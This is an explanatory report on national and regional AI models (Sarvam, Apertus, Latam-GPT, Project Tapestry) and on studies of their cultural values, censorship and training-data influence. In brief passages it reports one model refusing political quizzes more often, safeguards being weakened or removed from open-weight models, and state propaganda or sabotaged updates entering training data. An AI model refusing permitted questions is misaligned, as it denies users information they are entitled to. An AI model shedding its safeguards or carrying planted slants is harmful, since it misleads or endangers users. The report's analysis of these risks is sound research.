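Even training a model from scratch within a country can leave it dependent on foreign technology and data. CIOL's *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India* reports that the Indian company Sarvam trained its current models in India on chips the government paid for, but with technical support from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Web text also comes disproportionately from Western users, whoever collects it. The term "from scratch" is also easy to apply loosely. In January 2026, South Korea's government dropped the search company Naver from its national model programme, partly because Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process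 images.

The cheaper route is to train an existing open-weight model further, either on a large body of local text or on a smaller set of questions and answers in local languages. Latam-GPT, a project led from Chile, adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 for a reported $550,000. The adapted model keeps whatever its first developer put into it. It usually keeps the tokeniser too, so a language that was expensive to use with the original model stays expensive. The country also needs someone to release a better base model when the current one becomes outdated. Singapore's SEA-LION project reduces that risk by adapting several developers' models, including Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which runs the project, told Ibrahim that Apertus appealed because researchers can find out exactly what data went into it.

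The table compares five programmes. Few of them publish user numbers, so the last column gives whatever evidence of use there is.

| Programme | Largest model (parameters) | Base model | Languages | Funding | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | 70 billion | Its own | 1,800+ in the training text | Public; 10 million+ GPU hours, shared with other models | 4 million downloads, about 70 known deployments (September 2026) |
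| Sarvam (India) | 105 billion | Its own; earlier, Mistral's | 22 Indian | Investors, $346 million in 2026; public computing | 2 million conversations a day (July 2026) |
| BharatGen (India) | 17 billion | Its own, developed with Nvidia | 22 Indian | Public; 9.89 billion rupees (about $110 million) | Unveiled in February 2026 |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | 70 billion | Apertus, Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Several Southeast Asian | Public; part of a S$70 million programme | Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on it |
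| Latam-GPT (Latin America) | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 | Mainly Spanish and Portuguese | Regional development bank and Chilean research centre; about $550,000 | Released in February 2026 |

The figures for BharatGen come from Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). Download counts are a poor guide to use because they can include repeat downloads by the same company and don't show how many people each download serves. Sarvam's conversation count is the company's own and includes calls that its software handles for other businesses.

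### Indian models and Indian values

Developers of regional models mostly test them on language tasks such as translation and summarising. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models made for India also reflect Indian values and customs. It compared six of them with six global models, including GPT-4o. The Indian models had 7 to 24 billion parameters. Four were adapted from global models also in the study, so the researchers could see what the local training had changed.

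The first test placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map by asking them the ten survey questions, 100 times each with varied instructions. With ordinary English prompts, all six Indian models were further from India on the map than the United States is, which means an average American would be a better stand-in for an average Indian than any of the models.

Telling the models that they were an average person in India moved the global ones about 20% closer to India but the Indian ones only 6%. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer, but mainly because they shifted towards the United States, which happened to bring them closer to India too. The best Indian model, Sarvam-M, passed the yardstick with some prompts. However, it always stayed nearer to the United States than to India, and Mistral 3.1, the French model it was adapted from, was closer to India than it was.

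The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question the researchers compared a model's spread of answers with each country's, on a similarity scale *S* from 0 to 1, and calculated its tilt:

tilt = [S(model, India) − S(model, US)] / [1 − S(India, US)].

The numerator is positive if the model is more similar to Indians and negative if it is more similar to Americans. The denominator is the largest difference possible on that question, so the tilt ranges from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). Suppose a model's similarity is 0.50 to Indians and 0.60 to Americans. If the similarity between the two publics is 0.60, the tilt is −0.10 / 0.40 = −0.25. If it is only 0.20, the largest possible difference is greater, so the tilt is −0.10 / 0.80 = −0.125.

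No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M had a tilt of −0.22, which was more American than the Mistral model it came from. (GPT-4o was left out because the method needs probabilities that OpenAI does not reveal.)

A poor score on this test isn't always a fault. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern their country, 53% of Indians said it would be very or somewhat good, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad". Many Indians would want an assistant to say that, but the answer lowers the model's score. Sarvam-M's answers were also far more uniform than those of Americans, 63% of whom chose "very bad".

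### Customs and everyday writing

The results of the other two tests are harder to excuse, because those tests measure knowledge and skill. One had 46 questions about Indian customs and 20 about American ones. All twelve models did better on the American questions, though these may have been easier. Comparing each Indian model with the model it was adapted from avoids that problem, because both answered the same questions.

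| Original → Indian version | Correct on India | Correct on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only one of the four knew more about India after its Indian training, and it gained just three points.

The last test described small social situations and asked whether someone had behaved acceptably. In one, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 got this right, while Sarvam-M called it acceptable. When the question named the country but didn't spell out the custom, Sarvam-M's accuracy on Indian situations was 35%, hardly better than guessing among three options, compared with 61% for Mistral 3.1. Sarvam-M improved slightly on American situations,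 so it hadn't just become worse at answering questions in this format.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether any of this affects ordinary use by having 115 Indians write about a favourite food, festival and public figure, as well as an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some had no AI help. The others got sentence completions from GPT-4o, from Sarvam-M, or from Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian.

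Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures, such as pizza or Oprah Winfrey, were non-Indian 92% of the time. For a festival, it suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed a barbecue. With the extra instruction, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it still described them in the style of a travel brochure, with "spices that tell a story".

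The researchers also measured how similar each group's essays were to those of Indians who wrote alone. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M. The difference is statistically significant but small, so Sarvam-M changed people's writing slightly less than the foreign model did. The extra instruction raised the figure only to 0.578.

### Why the local training did so little

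Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text that Indians wrote about their own lives. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated many of their training examples from English into Hindi or other Indian languages. A translated question about planning a barbecue teaches a model the Hindi words for an American custom. Original Hindi material was scarce (one source was about 6,000 how-to articles), while the base models had already been trained on a huge amount of mostly Western text.

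This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare a model trained on translated text with one trained on native text to test it. If it is right, countries need new writing, recordings and interviews more than new chips. It would also explain how a model can become more fluent in Hindi without learning anything about India.

The findings apply best to small models that developers adapted cheaply. They don't cover the 30- and 105-billion-parameter models that Sarvam released in 2026. Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open source models* (2026) reports that the company built them from scratch, training the smaller one on 16 trillion tokens. These models might therefore do better, although one Indian model in the study, Krutrim-2, also appears to have been trained from scratch and still leaned towards American opinion. The study also covers only one country, treats it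 as having one culture, and relies on a few dozen questions in each test of customs.

Surveys may also be a poor guide to how people want to be advised. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a values questionnaire and then ranked the values that mattered in particular situations. A person's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who favoured independence in general might favour conformity on questions about the law. A model could therefore do badly on the World Values Survey and still give suitable advice to a Jordanian or an Indian, or do well and give bad advice. Sarvam-M also did poorly on the tests of etiquette and writing, which avoid this weakness.

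### Evidence from other countries

The Asian study also tested models made for particular regions and models fine-tuned on cultural data. Asking the models to play a member of the community helped, but a random sample of local people still represented the community much better. The people the models simulated varied less than real people and resembled adults under 45 more than older people. In Singapore, they were closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to smaller ones such as Eurasians.

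China offers a better test of training from scratch, because its companies have plenty of money, skilled engineers and a huge amount of Chinese text. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with survey scores for six countries. Yet DeepSeek's V3.1 was the closest of the eight to the United States, and DeepSeek's models were the furthest from China. The French model Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries, including France.

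These results concern everyday values, so they don't necessarily contradict the finding by Buyl and colleagues that Chinese models describe political figures differently from American ones. A Chinese developer has strong reasons to control what its model says about Hong Kong dissidents but little reason to care how it ranks patience against ambition. Local development may therefore change a model's politics while leaving its everyday values much as the training text made them. That would be a problem for anyone who wants national models for the sake of culture, because politics is what a government is most likely to want to shape.

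Some evidence suggests that a country may not need its own model to get local answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) concludes that the language of a question can significantly steer a model towards a country's opinions. This fits poorly with the small effect of Hindi on the Indian models' opinions, though the studies used different models and questions. Large global models also came closer to Indian opinion when Wedgwood and colleagues asked them to predict it, so a large foreign model with a good prompt may well describe Indian opinion better than a small Indian model does.

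Feedback from local users might help a model learn local values, but people rate answers mostly for other reasons. The Asian study looked at an existing collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, in which people explained why they preferred one answer to another. They mentioned helpfulness in 55.7% of cases and agreement with their values in 11.4%. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Apertus team began to receive voluntary feedback in September 2026 from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton. That feedback should make Apertus more useful, but it may not bring its answers much closer to Swiss values.

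### Whether people use local models

LeCun has conceded that people will use the best system available, and the consumer market in India supports this. Sensor Tower figures in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) put ChatGPT at 330 million monthly users there in May 2026, Gemini at 229 million and Claude at 72 million. Sarvam's own assistant, Indus, handles 22 languages, but it began with a waiting list because Sarvam had too little computing power in India to serve everyone (Outlook Business, *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models*). Sarvam's revenue in the financial year to March 2026 was 451 million rupees, or about $5 million, and Indians spent two and a half times that on ChatGPT's app in the following three months.

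South Korea's local assistants were similarly far behind ChatGPT. Doubao in China and Alisa in Russia are the exceptions, but OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in either country, so they don't show that a local assistant can compete successfully with stronger foreign ones. ByteDance and Yandex also had huge audiences before they had assistants.

The Swiss project, Apertus, isn't aimed at the general public. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and that others should build on it. Anyone can chat with it free through the Public AI service, so price isn't what keeps people away. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025.

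Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* (2026) gives a rare comparison in actual use. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city in two versions, one using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the other using Apertus. Both gave acceptable answers about four times in five. By a stricter standard, 72% of the OpenAI model's answers were good, against 55% for Apertus. When someone asked in French whether it spoke French, Apertus declined to answer. But it did better on the rules for using the city's waste dump, giving details and sources where the OpenAI model was vague.

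Liip describes these as practical measures for its own product, and the two versions mostly answered questions from different people. But GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model from 2024, so the gap with the best assistants must have been larger. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, has narrowed the gap. Liip's head of generative AI projects told Ibrahim that the company had not yet used Apertus in work for clients.

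### Where local models have found customers

Institutions choose models differently from individuals. The Swiss canton of Ticino is moving its translation of official documents to Apertus. Its migration office handles personal papers in many languages and can't send them to just any company, so a model that translates well and runs locally suits it better than a more capable one hosted abroad. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

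In India, Sarvam's technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. Maharashtra has approved Sarvam's Indus for about 2,500 officials, who will use it to draft notes, translate papers and search old records, according to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work*. The data will stay in India, and the state will be able to inspect the systems. Sarvam's low price also helps. Its largest model, upgraded in November 2026, costs 25 rupees per million output tokens. Sarvam says the model performs about as well on benchmarks as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for much less money, according to Kanchwala's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*.

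For these buyers the "best system" is the one that meets their rules on data, works in the right languages and fits the budget. LeCun's concession is therefore less damaging than it sounds, and governments can create a market for local models by buying them. But apart from Bajour's, most of these uses, such as translating a residence permit or drafting a memo, have little to do with what the public learns and believes, which is LeCun's concern. The 2,500 officials in Maharashtra, for example, will probably still use ChatGPT at home to ask about the election.

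Sarvam's business shows how hard it is to sustain a company on local models alone. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned on 17 November 2026 that dependence on foreign AI could make India a digital colony. The same week, the company opened Token Factory, a service that lets customers choose among several models, including Chinese ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes the anger that followed. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), the government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and the company said the service ran on chips it had bought with private money.

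The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Token Factory runs on computers in India, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), so a Chinese developer can't see the data or switch the models off, though its training choices remain in them. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame a policy that backs a few chosen companies without building an industry around them. Investors have also concentrated their money, with Sarvam taking 87% of what start-ups working on AI for Indian languages raised in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). The local alternative to a few foreign firms is therefore nearly a single Indian firm.

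A local model with few users still has some value as insurance. If an American company withdrew its assistant or began to slant it, a country with working models, trained engineers and its own computers could offer a replacement within weeks instead of years. The replacement would be worse than the original, and for many purposes a downloaded Chinese model would serve just as well. But a country whose engineers can train models can also correct them, which a country that only downloads models may be unable to do.

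## Open models trained jointly by many countries

Few countries can afford to keep a national model close to the leading ones. The AI Alliance (2026) estimates that training a leading model in the usual way, with one owner in charge of all the data and computers, takes a budget of more than $200 million. LeCun proposes that many countries train a single model together and share the cost, and the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 to try this.

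Tapestry's partners would contribute text and computing power to one shared base model, which each could then adapt into a model of its own. Contributing would give them a say in the shared model that users of Llama or Qwen don't have in theirs. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) says there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", where the frontier is the most capable models anywhere. The project aims to match or beat those models because the Alliance agrees with LeCun that people won't use a worse one.

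### How separate sites train one model

Some of the most useful text that countries hold can't legally leave their borders. Federated training avoids this problem by sending the model to the text. As Wampler explains in *Consortium Training* (2026), phones can learn to recognise faces this way. Each phone trains a copy of a model on its owner's face and sends back only the changes to the model, which a central computer merges with changes from millions of other phones.

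Tapestry would do the same with a few dozen large data centres, in a repeating cycle.

1. A coordinator sends every site the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. Each site sends back its new parameters, or the difference between the new and the old ones.
4. The coordinator merges these into one model, sends the result to every site, and the cycle starts again.

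The chips in an ordinary data centre exchange results every few steps over very fast connections, but Tapestry's sites exchange results so rarely that the public internet is fast enough.

The standard rule for step 4, federated averaging, gives each site a weight in proportion to its data:

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K.

Here w_k is the value that site *k* sends for one parameter, n_k is the amount of text it trained on, and *n* is the total for all *K* sites. The coordinator repeats the sum for every parameter in the model.

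Suppose a Hindi site trains on 900 documents and sets a parameter to 0.2, while a Santali site trains on 100 documents and sets it to 0.8. Weighting by data gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, close to the Hindi site's own value. Equal weighting gives 0.5, and a rule that limited any site to 70% of the total would give 0.38. The merging rule therefore determines how much a small language counts. Neither extreme is obviously fair, since weighting by data leaves Santali with little influence, while equal weighting makes each Santali document count nine times as much as a Hindi one and could make the model worse for far more people.

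The AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* still lists the weighting of contributions as an open question, along with how often sites should send them and who decides. The Alliance plans a governing board of major contributors, so the partners with the most data may end up deciding how much the amount of data matters. The small demonstration program in the Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* limits any one participant's influence and rejects contributions below a minimum quality, but a quality test that relied mostly on Hindi or English could work against Santali.

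Keeping text local does not fully protect it. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from the updates that sites share after a single training step. The Alliance expects an update that covers thousands of steps to reveal less, but its demonstration program has no formal privacy guarantee. The finished model could also memorise private text and repeat it to users, which Wampler lists as one of the hard problems.

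A participant could also send bad updates on purpose. Pluralis, which is developing another system for training with many participants, warns that some may send random updates because real ones cost more to produce. Tapestry's partners are known institutions with reputations to lose, so a more likely danger is a government that uses propaganda as training data at its site. The Alliance has discussed letting reviewers check each contribution and undo it later, though by then the other sites may have spent weeks training a model that includes it.

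### The first results

Tapestry finished its first trials on 1 September 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), four sites took part, one run by BharatGen in India, one by Monash University in Australia, and the others in Sydney and Virginia. The sites exchanged only model parameters, so each site's training text stayed where it was.

When the sites merged their copies of the model half as many times, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Alliance's summary doesn't give the measure, so it is hard to tell how much a user would notice. A likely reason for the drop is that the copies drift apart between merges, and the average of two very different settings may suit neither site. This is a problem for the project because infrequent merging lets distant sites manage without fast connections.

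Unequal hardware caused a different problem. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. A generous merging rule wouldn't help Santali speakers if their site's updates arrived after the Hindi site had finished.

When one site lost its connection, the other carried on from the latest update it had received. This helps partners in places with unreliable networks and keeps any one site from holding up the rest for long.

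The AI Alliance also reports that further training on texts about a culture changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. In June, the Alliance had announced progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, without giving figures.

### The Egyptian pilot

The finding about culture comes from an experiment described in *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* by jneums (2026), a contributor to the project's public code repository. The experiment used continued pretraining (CPT), which means training a base model further on new text, to test whether texts about a culture's values move a model towards that culture more than other texts in the same language do.

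jneums took a small open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and trained one copy on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as law, religion, family and ethics. A second copy got a similar amount of Arabic text about weather, sport, mathematics and biology. Both copies then answered the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, in Arabic, and jneums measured how far each had moved towards Egypt's position. Arabic Wikipedia is in standard Arabic and has writers from many countries, so the texts represented Arabic-speaking culture in general more than Egypt, and Egyptian dialect played no part.

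Before the experiment, jneums set four conditions for a pass. The copy trained on values had to move at least 0.05 towards Egypt, and its lead over the other copy had to be at least twice the noise. It also had to keep nearly all its general ability, and its rate of refusing harmful requests could fall by no more than 0.10.

In the last of eleven runs, the copy trained on values ended up 0.051 closer to Egypt than the other copy. jneums repeated the experiment on four different selections of articles, and the gap was three times the variation between them. Ability and refusals did not deteriorate. But the copy trained on values had moved only 0.039 towards Egypt, which was too little to meet that one condition of the experiment, though two of the four selections met it. The rest of the gap arose because the other copy had moved slightly away from Egypt.

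The movement of 0.039 missed an arbitrary threshold by 0.011, but its small size matters more than the miss. One unit on the pilot's scale equals 2.5 units on the published map, so the movement is roughly a tenth of a unit on that map. GPT-4o was 4.10 units from Jordan when Tao and colleagues measured it. A bigger collection of text might have a bigger effect, but this movement would hardly show on the map.

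The earlier runs are good reason to be cautious about this kind of result. In the fifth run, the lead of the copy trained on values was more than seven times the noise, but it disappeared in the sixth, which used freshly downloaded articles. The noise estimate had covered only repeated runs on the same articles, so it left out the variation that came from the choice of articles. The tenth run passed all four conditions, with a movement of 0.051. For the eleventh, jneums used several selections of articles and replaced an estimate of Egypt's position with the published figure. The movement fell back below the threshold.

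The effect appeared only in the base model. In the version of Qwen already trained as an assistant, it disappeared once jneums varied the selection of articles. A country that wants its texts to influence an assistant's values may therefore have to add them before assistant training, and then do that training itself. Prompting also worked well compared with training on the articles. In several early runs, telling the model to answer as an Egyptian moved it further than the training did, and in the tenth run the training was only slightly ahead.

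Behaviour is what matters most to the man in Amman who wants advice about his father's business. To test it, jneums had the model write what it would do in a given situation, and a program judged which of several set actions the answer most resembled. None of the copies moved noticeably in the fifth run. In the tenth, the copy of the base model trained on values moved towards Egypt by 0.067. Overall, the Alliance still concludes that behaviour did not change significantly.

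### The next stage

The second milestone was due to run from September to November 2026. The partners planned to move from two sites to many and work out how often to merge when their computers differ. They would also try to get cultural training to change behaviour as well as survey answers, and turn draft rules on data into terms that partners can sign. New partners include Common Crawl and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators. At the end of November, the latest posts on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page included no results from this stage.

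According to the roadmap, the project will train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and produce the first national versions. Governments and companies are expected to start using its models in the first half of 2027. The project would try to train a frontier model from the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if it has enough computing power, data and money by then. LeCun has called the project "a test of whether frontier AI can be built as open infrastructure". In the meantime, Tapestry plans to start from another developer's open-weight model, so its first products will inherit that developer's choices.

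### Reaching the frontier

Sceptics can point out that if Tapestry attempted a frontier model in late 2027, it would be trying to catch up with companies that keep improving their own models. Those companies have their chips in one place and don't need a vote on how to merge. Tapestry would have to overcome the drawbacks of infrequent merging and unequal hardware, and raise a great deal of money from governments that also want to fund their own models.

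The AI Alliance's main reply is that its partners have text the companies lack. It cites a forecast that developers could exhaust the public stock of human text between about 2026 and 2032, while institutions hold vast amounts that have never been online. That text could give Tapestry an advantage in Odia law or Vietnamese farming. It is less clear that it would improve a model's mathematics or programming, and rich companies can also buy access to private text.

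Another reply is that most countries don't need frontier models. geopolitique.eu's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues that models are becoming commodities, and that for most specific public-interest uses the product built around the model matters more than the model itself. This fits Ticino's choice of Apertus for its translations. But this reply requires giving up the Alliance's own thesis about performance, and it doesn't help with the general public, most of whom choose ChatGPT.

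Jonathan Schwarz, who led a technical report for Thomson Reuters, argues that many institutions can reach frontier performance by training existing open-weight models further. If he is right, countries could get much of what Tapestry offers sooner and more cheaply. Many suppliers already take a similar route. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that most products sold as "sovereign" are built on foreign technology. A joint base model would still protect countries if other developers retreated from openness as Meta did, even if it stayed a year or two behind the frontier. Governments may decide that they have better uses for the money, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it for a country behind the frontier.

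### One base model for everyone

If Tapestry succeeded completely, most of the world's assistants might be built on a single base model. They would resemble the ten imaginary assistants that all omitted the same famine. A mistake in the shared text, or a merging rule that favoured large languages, would affect every country at once. Abiri and Towfigh's doubts about fine-tuning would also apply to the national versions.

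The Alliance replies that the base model is meant to supply ability, and that each partner then adds its own values, laws and customs. In its workshop report, it promises "not one model to rule them all". The Egyptian pilot offers little support for this so far, because further training on a culture's texts barely changed the model. But the pilot was tiny, and a national programme could use thousands of times more text, as well as its own raters and rules.

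Merging might also gradually reduce the differences between the partners' contributions. jneums wrote a test that repeatedly averages models trained on different cultures to see whether they stay distinct or converge. The published version ran only on a toy model with placeholder texts, so the question remains open.

A shared base model is much less of a problem for keeping power dispersed, because a partner that disliked a new version could keep the old one and continue training it. The partners' assistants would share blind spots, but nobody could suddenly slant them all. Tapestry would also have to displace other base models, such as Qwen, Llama and Apertus, before it created a monoculture. Alongside them, it would add variety.

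### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't get them back. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's, and run it where nobody monitors them. Laboratories that restrict their strongest models argue that publishing the weights is too dangerous for systems that could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can block a dangerous request, ban a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model.

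Safeguards can weaken even when nobody is trying to remove them. In the ninth run of the Egyptian pilot, training the assistant version of Qwen on Wikipedia articles cut the share of harmful requests it refused from 100% to 88%. Someone who set out to remove the refusals could presumably lower that share much further.

LeCun replies with a comparison to the printing press. He told the Lex Fridman podcast in 2024 that printing helped cause about two centuries of religious conflict in Europe, but also spread knowledge and made the Enlightenment possible. The Ottoman Empire, by contrast, banned printing in Arabic for about 200 years, though historians dispute how strict the ban was. LeCun thinks governments that restrict open models for fear of misuse would repeat the Ottoman mistake.

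The comparison is a fair warning about what a society loses when a few people control a source of knowledge. It is weaker on misuse, because a press only copies what somebody has already worked out, while a capable model can help its user with steps they couldn't manage alone. A model could also cause harm faster than books, leaving less time to adapt.

LeCun's side has a stronger point about companies' ability to withdraw a model, since a company that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a country. Digital Journal's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic had pulled its top models from foreign markets. A speaker at the Alliance's New York meeting that month cited the suspension of access to Anthropic's model "Fable" as a reason for institutions to own their infrastructure.

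The danger an open model adds depends on what criminals can already do with existing models, so the objection grows stronger as Tapestry gets closer to its goal. A model that trailed the best open-weight ones would add almost no risk, but few people would choose it. If Tapestry built the best model in the world, it would attract users everywhere, but publishing the weights would also give its abilities to anyone who wanted to misuse them. The partners could keep their strongest model among themselves and publish it a year or two later, when defences had improved. They would still avoid depending on a single company, but dozens of sites would have to guard the weights, and countries outside the consortium would depend on its members' goodwill for access.

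## National control: why sovereignty is not the same as pluralism

A country that trained its own model, or helped to train Tapestry's, would gain control of an assistant, but its citizens wouldn't necessarily gain any choice. A country has *sovereignty* if no foreign company or government can change or withdraw the assistant its people use. *Pluralism* depends on whether users can reach views that differ from one another and from the government's.

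Sovereignty and pluralism can exist without each other. China has a lot of sovereignty because it makes its own assistants, but it allows little variety in their answers on subjects that matter to the Communist Party. Brazil is closer to the opposite. The assistants Brazilians use most are foreign, and companies in California could change them overnight. But a Brazilian who distrusts ChatGPT's account of a corruption case can ask Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek, and the Brazilian government runs none of them.

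Variety between countries can therefore go with uniformity within each, as in the earlier case of one assistant per country.

### How governments shape answers

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They build on older laws. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, lists the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and rules on online content from 2020, which make companies filter content and penalise those that don't. A company must also register its service with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

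The effect on answers is large. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. According to CEIAS's summary, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate. All these gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions, as one would expect from censorship. Sensitivity shouldn't matter so much if the Chinese models were simply weaker or built for a different market.

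A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals and also for answers that leave out or play down important facts, which they call soft censorship. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in the UN's six official languages. Models from all three places withheld something, mostly in ways that suited the maker's home audience, and they seldom combined refusals with omissions.

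Variety between countries is useful because a foreign assistant may discuss what a domestic one avoids. However, it helps only people who can access the foreign assistant, whose maker may have sympathies of its own. DeepSeek, for example, has a sizeable audience in Russia, but Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese models tend to describe Russian leaders favourably.

Some of the censorship is also in the model weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research finding that DeepSeek's R1 avoided political subjects in several languages and that models distilled from it inherited this avoidance. That suggests the avoidance comes from training and not just from a filter on the company's servers. A foreign company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers may therefore still get some of the censorship that China's regulator wanted.

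In the United States, President Trump signed an order in July 2025 called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order is much narrower than China's rules, since it covers only what the government buys and leaves companies free to sell the public something else. But Brookings points out that its broad definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Many Americans would call a model that avoided those subjects biased. The industry has no shared test of political bias, so much depends on what the buyer thinks neutral means.

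A company that sells one model to both government agencies and the public has a reason to adjust it for everyone. Apart from Grok, the mainstream assistants that Brookings tested in 2025 showed little sign of this. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, refused to answer political quizzes far more often than the version before it, though Anthropic may have had other reasons. Refusing these quizzes withholds less information than refusing to discuss a massacre, because an assistant that won't say which party it prefers can still explain what each party proposes.

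The Latvian company Tilde, whose model TildeOpen covers European languages including Russian, has had to deal with another government's influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law has narrowed what people can write. Since Russia extended its ban on "LGBT propaganda" in 2023, for instance, most Russian web pages on the subject reflect the state's position, because the law suppresses other views. Russia also spreads propaganda abroad, and in 2024 a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 websites that did so in several languages.

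Tilde filters Russian text more strictly than other text, partly by topic. Without filtering, its model would have learned from a web that the Kremlin had already censored. Filtering replaced the Kremlin's judgment with the company's, and Latvia's large Russian-speaking minority had no obvious part in the decision. The filtering seems justified, but it shows that even a well-meant sovereign model involves somebody deciding which political views the model should learn from text in a minority's language.

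### The same question in two languages

The Russian case suggests that a government can influence assistants it neither regulates nor buys, by controlling the text they learn from. The best evidence for this comes from six linked studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026).

Researchers asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. American models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Fortune*. The same pattern appeared in questions that real users asked, and in questions about Russia and North Korea.

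Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large open collection of web text that developers use to train models, for material that the Chinese state had written or coordinated. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched such material, which was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text.

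None of this shows that the state text causes the favourable answers. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this by training an open-weight model, Llama 2, a little further on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, against about 50% if the training had no effect. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The model trained on state-coordinated media also became more favourable in other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

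These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable than another, not how slanted the answers were, so a slight but consistent shift could produce a high figure. Llama 2 was also old and fairly small by 2026.

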